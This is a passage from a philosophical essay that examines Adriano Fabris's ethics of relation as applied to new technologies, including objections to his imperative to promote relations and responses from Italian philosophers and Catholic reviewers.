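A substitute teacher, however, has only one class and some authority over it. Fabris had earlier written that he was responsible for all the relations in which he might "virtually" become involved, and nobody can act on a responsibility that broad. Jonas avoided part of this difficulty by directing his imperative at public policy more than private conduct. Fabris addresses everyone, but also holds that people cannot regain control over artificial agents. In his 2022 article, he leaves one practical option by granting that human choices can still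 shape the criteria designers build into machines.

### One principle for people and machines

The 2021 lecture gives the fullest later statement of this ethics. In it, Fabris thinks three older approaches fit badly now that both people and devices act, because all three deal primarily with human action. They are an ethics of human nature, which derives right conduct from what human beings are; an ethics of virtue, which asks what makes a good character; and an ethics of utility, which judges actions by their results.

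That reason works well against an ethics based on human nature, since a warehouse robot has no human nature to fulfil. It is weaker against virtue ethics, since philosophers were adapting it to the interaction between people and machines, as Fabris himself acknowledged in 2022. It has almost no force against utilitarianism, which counts the people hurt on a road the same way whether a person or a program was driving. The 2022 article has a better objection to utilitarianism, that artificial agents can calculate the effects of their actions more widely than people can but cannot anticipate every situation in which they will have to apply the principle. Human beings cannot anticipate every situation either, so this is a problem for anyone who acts on predicted results.

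The chapter on implicit ethics suggests another reason to distrust utility. If usefulness is already the highest value in technological systems, a critic who also appeals to usefulness may end up judging them by their own standard. But utilitarians use a different standard, which is how well people fare, and would object to a telephone menu that worked perfectly but left callers in despair.

Fabris looks for an ethical principle in the structure of action rather than in the agent or the result. To act, he says, is to set up relations, whoever acts and in whatever environment. A person who sends a message sets up a relation, and so does the server that passes it on. He derives from this an imperative to promote ever new relations, to widen and extend them, and not to block them. He considers a relation good if it is "fertile", meaning that it gives rise to other relations. The imperative should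 guide people both within each environment, online or offline, and in choosing between environments. They may use it to exclude actions that conflict with it, and if necessary to block them.

In a summary of his position first given in 2010, Fabris separated two sides of action. Action puts things into relation, and a person can also know, want and choose that relation. A server has at most the first side. People can therefore judge what a machine does against the imperative, but only people can adopt it. An instruction to "promote new relations" has to be directed at the company that designs a social network, because the network cannot decide to follow it.

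### "TeorEtica" and "RelAzione"

That summary comes from a discussion of *TeorEtica* (2010), the book in which Fabris worked out the ethics of relation two years before *Etica delle nuove tecnologie*. The title joins the Italian words for theoretical philosophy and ethics. Coda, Gamberini and colleagues (2011) quote the 2010 book's main formulas in a published round table, also titled *TeorEtica*.

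Fabris begins by arguing that a theory can be true and still give people no reason to care about what it describes. In his account, a theorist looks at the world as a spectator looks at a play, standing outside it, judging it and perhaps even weeping, but knowing that it is all happening to someone else. Fabris thinks that this indifference lies behind much everyday violence, and that only a relation that involves people can overcome it.

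He then makes relation the first principle. In his view, relations make a person, much as knots make a net, rather than linking people who already exist without them. Medieval philosophers held that the good spreads itself (*bonum diffusivum sui*), and Fabris applies this to relations: "it is a good relation that generates relations". He compares his criterion to Immanuel Kant's test of whether the rule behind an action could hold as a law for everyone.

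In *RelAzione* (2016), the capital letter brings out *azione*, "action", inside the word for relation. The subtitle calls the book "a performative philosophy", one that tries to do what it describes. In the 2021 replies, Fabris says he took the risk of making the book's form match its content. In the 2021 lecture, he refers readers to this book for the details of the ethics of relation. Elsewhere he traces the principle back to Enzo Paci, a twentieth-century Italian philosopher who developed his own "relationism".

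### From relation to duty

If everything is already in relation, it is not obvious why anyone has a duty to promote relations. Gravity connects the Earth and the Moon, for example, without creating any duty between them. In an essay on the philosopher Carmelo Vigna, Fabris writes that an ontology of relation, which describes what exists in terms of relations, is in itself ethics. Chiurco (2021), in *L'esistere preso sul serio*, objects that Fabris uses "relation" both for what exists and for what is good, without distinguishing the two.

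In his reply, Fabris concedes much. He says the structure of the world gives people "good reasons" to act relationally, but these reasons have no ethical force until people choose to act on them. He compares this to free climbing, in which the climber uses holds in the rock but cannot rest on any of them for long. He draws his reasons from contemporary physics, which he says shows that the world is a single whole, and from the climatic, geopolitical and social emergencies that follow when people ignore this.

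Like gravity, the physics gives people no reason to act. The emergencies do, because floods and wars hurt people, but this is an argument from results, which Fabris had set aside along with utility.

Fabris adapts another argument from Aristotle, who defended the principle of non-contradiction by showing that anyone who denies it has to rely on it. Fabris says that people who deny that they can act are already acting, and that people who reject relation still stand in relation to what they reject. This shows that nobody can escape relations altogether, so it cannot also show which relations people ought to form. It gives a swindler no reason to stop, for example, because he already stands in relation to his victims.

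### The feed and the dinner table

Suppose a family of four eats together six evenings a week. Then they all start following a social feed, and within a year they have several hundred new contacts but eat together only twice a week. If the imperative to promote ever new relations is about the number of relations, the family fulfils it better by following the feed than by eating together.

Fossa reports Fabris's view that the smartphone uses up the space for immediate relations, because its users are in two places at once and give priority to the virtual one. Fabris advises people to rank their activities and decide when to put the device down. He also wrote a book on the ethics of eating, subtitled "Food and relation". Costanzo's review of it, *Fabris, A. (2019). Etica del mangiare*, opens with people who post photographs of their dishes as if they and their followers were sitting at the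 same table. She suspects some narcissism in the habit.

The imperative may not support this advice. Fabris can say that the meal is the more fertile relation, since children learn at the table how to wait, disagree and make up, which they need for later friendships. But the feed is fertile too, since each contact brings suggestions of further contacts, which is how such platforms grow. Fabris could reply that a follower who never exchanges a word with the person they follow has no relation with them. In *TeorEtica* he writes that the true relation is the good relation. But then "promote relations" just means "promote good relations", and the family still has to work out which ones are good.

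A relation's fertility, meaning its capacity to generate other relations, also can't determine whether it is good. In the 2021 replies Fabris admits that evil spreads itself too, as a malicious rumour does when each listener passes it on, so a relation can generate many others and still be bad. A good relation may also generate no others. If a nurse sits through the night with a dying patient who has no family, the relation they form is no less good because it ends in the morning.

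The comparison with Kant gives the imperative a better meaning. People could ask whether everyone could still form relations if everyone acted as they do, instead of counting the relations that an action adds. If every family gave up its shared meals for a feed, children would lose one of the main places where they learn to live with others, however many contacts they had. The nurse passes this test easily. So does a woman who leaves a violent husband, because she ends a relation that was cutting her off from everyone else.

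Read this way, the imperative gives the family a reason to protect some of its evenings, but it does not specify how many. Nor does it always favour family meals over the feed. For example, it favours the feed for a teenager whose parents mock him at every meal and whose only real friends are online.

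## How Italian philosophers and Catholic readers responded

Few writers seem to have discussed *Etica delle nuove tecnologie* at any length. Maria Benedetta Saponaro, who teaches bioethics at the University of Bari, drew on it in 2017, and Carlo Crosato wrote an article about its second edition in 2022. Most other responses, including the known Catholic ones, concern Fabris's related work, especially the 2010 book *TeorEtica*, the 2018 book on information and communication technologies and an article on digital environments.

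### Two readings of the 2012 book

Saponaro's title describes ethics as out of date in cyberspace, but she explains in her first lines that this is a provocation, because she also thinks ethics is necessary. Her diagnosis comes from the Italian philosopher Umberto Galimberti. People used to expect ethics to determine the ends and technique to provide the means, but Galimberti thinks the available means now determine which ends people pursue. A school that buys a tablet for every pupil, for example, may then look for lessons that use tablets. Saponaro adds that modern societies treat whatever is technically possible as morally permitted.

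She draws on Fabris for her reply, citing him in nine of her fifteen notes. Three of those notes cite the 2012 book, from which she takes the ideas of the mirror of the machines, the implicit ethics of technology and the "overall project of the world". But her main argument for ethics comes from his 2016 essay. A machine cannot choose the principles it follows, so human beings have to think about them. She concludes that ethics depends on making room for thought, so that people understand and justify an action before they carry it out.

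Galimberti's diagnosis and Fabris's remedy are hard to reconcile. If the available means decided people's ends, they would do so even for people who stopped to think. Saponaro needs the weaker claim that means influence choices without determining them, since the school can choose not to use its tablets. Her statement about what societies permit is also too strong as a description of the law, because Italy has banned human cloning since 2004. It better describes how people who make and buy devices tend to think.

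Saponaro also keeps the human being at the centre, since she says an action finds its justification there. This fits the 2016 essay much better than Fabris's position in 2022, by which time he had given up human-centred ethics.

In the philosophy journal *Iride*, Crosato asks whether the book's theses still help to interpret the world. According to his abstract, information and communication technologies changed so much in the nine years between the two editions that they turned people's habitat into an "infosphere", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's word for an environment of information that people share with artificial agents. Crosato goes back to the features that Fabris considered new in 2012 and built his theses on. He then proposes a further step inspired by intergenerational ethics, so he evidently thinks the arguments are worth extending.

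Fabris had already discussed Hans Jonas and the permanence of life on Earth. In an infosphere, responsibility to later generations has a different object from the one Jonas gave it, because people can inherit an information environment as well as a damaged planet. A girl whose parents have posted photographs of her since birth, for instance, grows up with a public record she never agreed to. But a platform may close within ten years, so it is much harder to predict what anyone will inherit from it than from nuclear waste.

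### What reviewers took from the later books

In his 2019 review of the 2018 book, Fossa places it in the same line of work as the 2012 one and considers both inseparable from Fabris's ethics of relation. His verdict is favourable. He praises Fabris's analysis of how people project human traits onto robots, and says that Fabris practises in the book the responsibility he recommends. His only reservation, which he does not develop, is that "autonomous technologies" is a widespread but problematic notion.

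The review brings out a theme less visible in the 2012 book's headings. Engineers describe communication as transmitting data from a sender to a receiver, and Fabris thinks this leaves out the shared setting that human communication creates and maintains. If a woman texts "I'm fine" to her sister, the phone delivers the same characters whether she is well or furious, but her sister knows which because they have lived together for years. Fossa reports Fabris's concern that people will come to understand their own conversations through the engineers' model because it is easier to measure and reproduce.

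In Fossa's summary, Fabris holds that social networks offer an important opportunity for virtue because they create new relations, but that their communities also harden into opposed "filter bubbles", groups whose members mostly encounter opinions they already share. Fossa could have objected by asking how one criterion can cover both points, but he does not.

He does mention that users can go beyond individual prudence by joining together and using legal means to renegotiate a platform's terms. A company will find several thousand customers in court harder to ignore than one dissatisfied customer.

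The Jesuit journal *La Civiltà Cattolica* also reviewed the book without raising an objection. Its reviewer discusses the relative autonomy of devices, the values hidden behind their apparent objectivity, and people's responsibility for settings they do not fully control. The reviewer stresses that a machine cannot decide to take on this responsibility.

La Civiltà Cattolica also reviewed *Etiche applicate*, a 2018 collection of 28 essays on applied ethics that Fabris edited. The review takes up the distinction between technique and technology but defines technology more narrowly, by its ability to regulate and even produce itself. Fabris's first example, the mechanical clock, would meet only half of this definition, because it regulates itself but does not make other clocks. The reviewer concludes that people with the power to design such systems bear more responsibility than ever. This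 is easier to act on than Fabris's view that everyone should take responsibility for machines, because regulators could start with the designers.

The review of the 2018 book slightly changes Fabris's ethics. The reviewer writes that people can redirect devices towards an ideal that matches "the relational structure of the person", and should favour applications that encourage wider and more fruitful relations without threatening freedom and dignity. Fabris finds relation in every kind of action, including a server's, whereas the reviewer finds it in the person. By appealing to dignity, the reviewer can also condemn a harmful relation, however many other relations it produces. But this returns the human being to the centre, where Fabris no longer wanted it.

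A reviewer in Rocca (2026), a Catholic-inspired magazine from Assisi, takes a more practical interest in *Insegnare con l'intelligenza artificiale*, the book on teaching that Fabris wrote with Loredana Perla. The reviewer thinks the outcome depends on teachers, who need a clear view of the situation and a sense of responsibility. The reviewer recommends the book for its framework for action, bibliography and online resources.

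### Looking for a standard of good and evil

The most searching questions came from a discussion of *TeorEtica* on 5 November 2010 at the Sophia University Institute, a Catholic institution near Florence. Coda and colleagues examined the ethics of relation that Fabris later applied to machines, though technology was not the subject of the discussion.

Paolo Gamberini, a theologian from Naples, asked whether the formula "the good is what promotes relations" specifies what is good or only describes the form that goodness takes. He answered on Fabris's behalf that the formula supplies the form, as Kant's imperative does, and that people find the content through concrete involvement with others. This helps less when someone's involvements conflict. A doctor who answers patients' messages during dinner is involved with both her patients and her children, and she can't work out from either involvement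 when to put the phone away.

Gamberini also concluded that no action is good or bad in itself, because its goodness lies in its capacity to generate new relations. Lying is wrong, on this account, because it damages communication. This is hard to reconcile with Catholic teaching, since Pope John Paul II wrote in 1993 that some acts are wrong whatever their circumstances or results. Gamberini did not mention the conflict. He ended by reversing the old saying "Plato is my friend, but truth is a greater friend", because he thought that people reach the truth only in friendship.

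The philosopher Vincenzo Vitiello suggested that Fabris's sentence "I am responsible" might be better as "I feel responsible". He thought "am" implied a certainty about oneself that would make a finite person the point on which the whole universe rests. A feeling of responsibility can extend just as far without that certainty. It may also begin outside the person who has it, as in the commandment "You shall not kill", which addresses its hearer as "you".

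Vitiello's wording suits the very wide responsibility that Fabris asks people to take on, but it cannot replace the narrower kind that a court assigns. If an engineer reports a fault in a car's braking software, her manager ignores the report and the car crashes, the manager is the one responsible, even if only the engineer feels guilty.

Vitiello also asked what moves people to stay faithful to relation. Socrates chose the argument that seemed best to him, but he was already relying on reason when he chose it. In the same way, Vitiello said, people make choices out of a fidelity they did not choose, and he accepted this as a limit of knowledge. Fabris made a similar point on the same occasion, saying that an involvement always lies behind the will and directs it. This makes it hard to know what to say to someone without that involvement, such as a platform owner who cares only about revenue.

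Massimo De Angelis returned to the question of standards in an exchange about digital technology. Fabris had opened an issue of the online magazine *Lisander* with an article calling for an "ecology" of digital environments. According to Lisander's *Digichiacchiere. Mitologie e filosofie dell'universo digitale*, this ecology would study both how people live in them and how they ought to. In *Un'etica o un'ascetica per essere liberi e governare il nuovo mondo?*, De Angelis accepts the description of digital technology as an environment and says he does not disagree with Fabris's ethics. But he asks what its sources and its criteria of good and evil are, and which models of virtue it offers.

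He is sure that machines cannot provide them. He argues that digital systems reduce everything to data, from a washing machine to a glance at the screen, then return to users what already matches their tastes and never contradict them. This describes many recommendation systems well, but designers can build software that contradicts its users, such as a program that finds mistakes in tax returns.

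De Angelis's larger worry is Western thought, which he argues produced modern technology by excluding God and became poorer as a result, because nothing remained beyond what people can calculate. He doubts that such a closed world can yield any ethics except the Epicurean pursuit of pleasure and safety. He would therefore prefer an *ascetica*, a discipline in which people detach themselves from the digital world in order to master it. His model is the Christian monk, who shared his cell with God. He contrasts the monk with the single person in a smart apartment, whose only company is an intelligent mirror. He thinks the West will probably fail to achieve this detachment.

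Epicurus is a poor choice for the other side of this contrast, because he taught his followers to give up unnecessary desires and be content with plain food and the company of friends, which would rule out much of what a phone offers. His example shows that people can practise detachment without believing in anything beyond the world. Belief in God would not settle the practical questions, since two devout families can disagree about the age at which a child should have a phone. But De Angelis is right that Fabris's advice to leave the virtual world from time to time assumes a strength of character that people have to acquire somehow. Monks, for example, had fixed hours and a community that helped them keep those hours.

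Paglia describes how people can agree on standards without first agreeing on their source. The Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life presented in February 2020, starts from human rights because people with different religions and world views can accept them. Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' food agency and an Italian minister signed it. It sets out six principles, including transparency and impartiality, and Paglia admits that putting them into practice takes continuing attention. Fabris would say that such principles still need a justification and a motive, but they at least gave the signatories something specific to debate.

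Paglia's article also gives some idea of how widely Catholic writers had taken up Fabris's work. Paglia refers readers to the theologian Paolo Benanti on the difference between technique and technology, and none of the article's 31 notes cites Fabris. One article can't establish how Catholic writers in general received Fabris, but it does show that the head of a Vatican academy could discuss many of the same topics without using his work.

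### Theology in the argument

Fabris had long-standing contacts with theologians. Piero Coda, the theologian who introduced the 2010 discussion, recalls that Fabris and Vitiello both spoke at a 1996 conference in Naples on "Trinitarian ontology", the attempt to understand everything that exists in the light of the relations between Father, Son and Holy Spirit. Thomas Aquinas taught that the divine persons are themselves relations, which closely resembles Fabris's claim that relations make a person.

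In his contribution to Coda and colleagues, Fabris compares the way relation reaches every particular thing with the action of the Spirit in the Trinity. He also says that his account of the universal as taking shape only in particular cases allows a first philosophical understanding of the incarnation, the Christian belief that God became man. Here the philosophy helps explain the doctrine without depending on it. Fabris also distinguishes the religious person, who lives the relation in faith, from the philosopher, who studies it and puts it into practice.

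In one footnote, Fabris goes further and restates his account of how people come to share a principle by saying that love of God motivates and directs the love of one's neighbour. His later religious writing similarly connects faith with motivation, which he thinks professional codes lack. Corriere del Ticino (2023), a Swiss newspaper, reports that his book on Christian belief describes faith as an ongoing relation that can influence people's personal and collective motives.

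Fabris's argument about technology does not depend on theology. The sixteen section headings in the second chapter of *Etica delle nuove tecnologie* range from the mobile phone to emerging technologies, and none contains a theological term. An atheist can accept that a machine does not choose its principles, or that users should be able to leave a virtual environment, for the same reasons as a believer.

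Christians who believe that God is a relation of love have a reason to think that relation is good, and a standard for judging a relation that spreads by deceit. Fabris writes his ethics for both believers and unbelievers and does not make this belief a premise, so he cannot use it to answer Gamberini's question about what the good contains.
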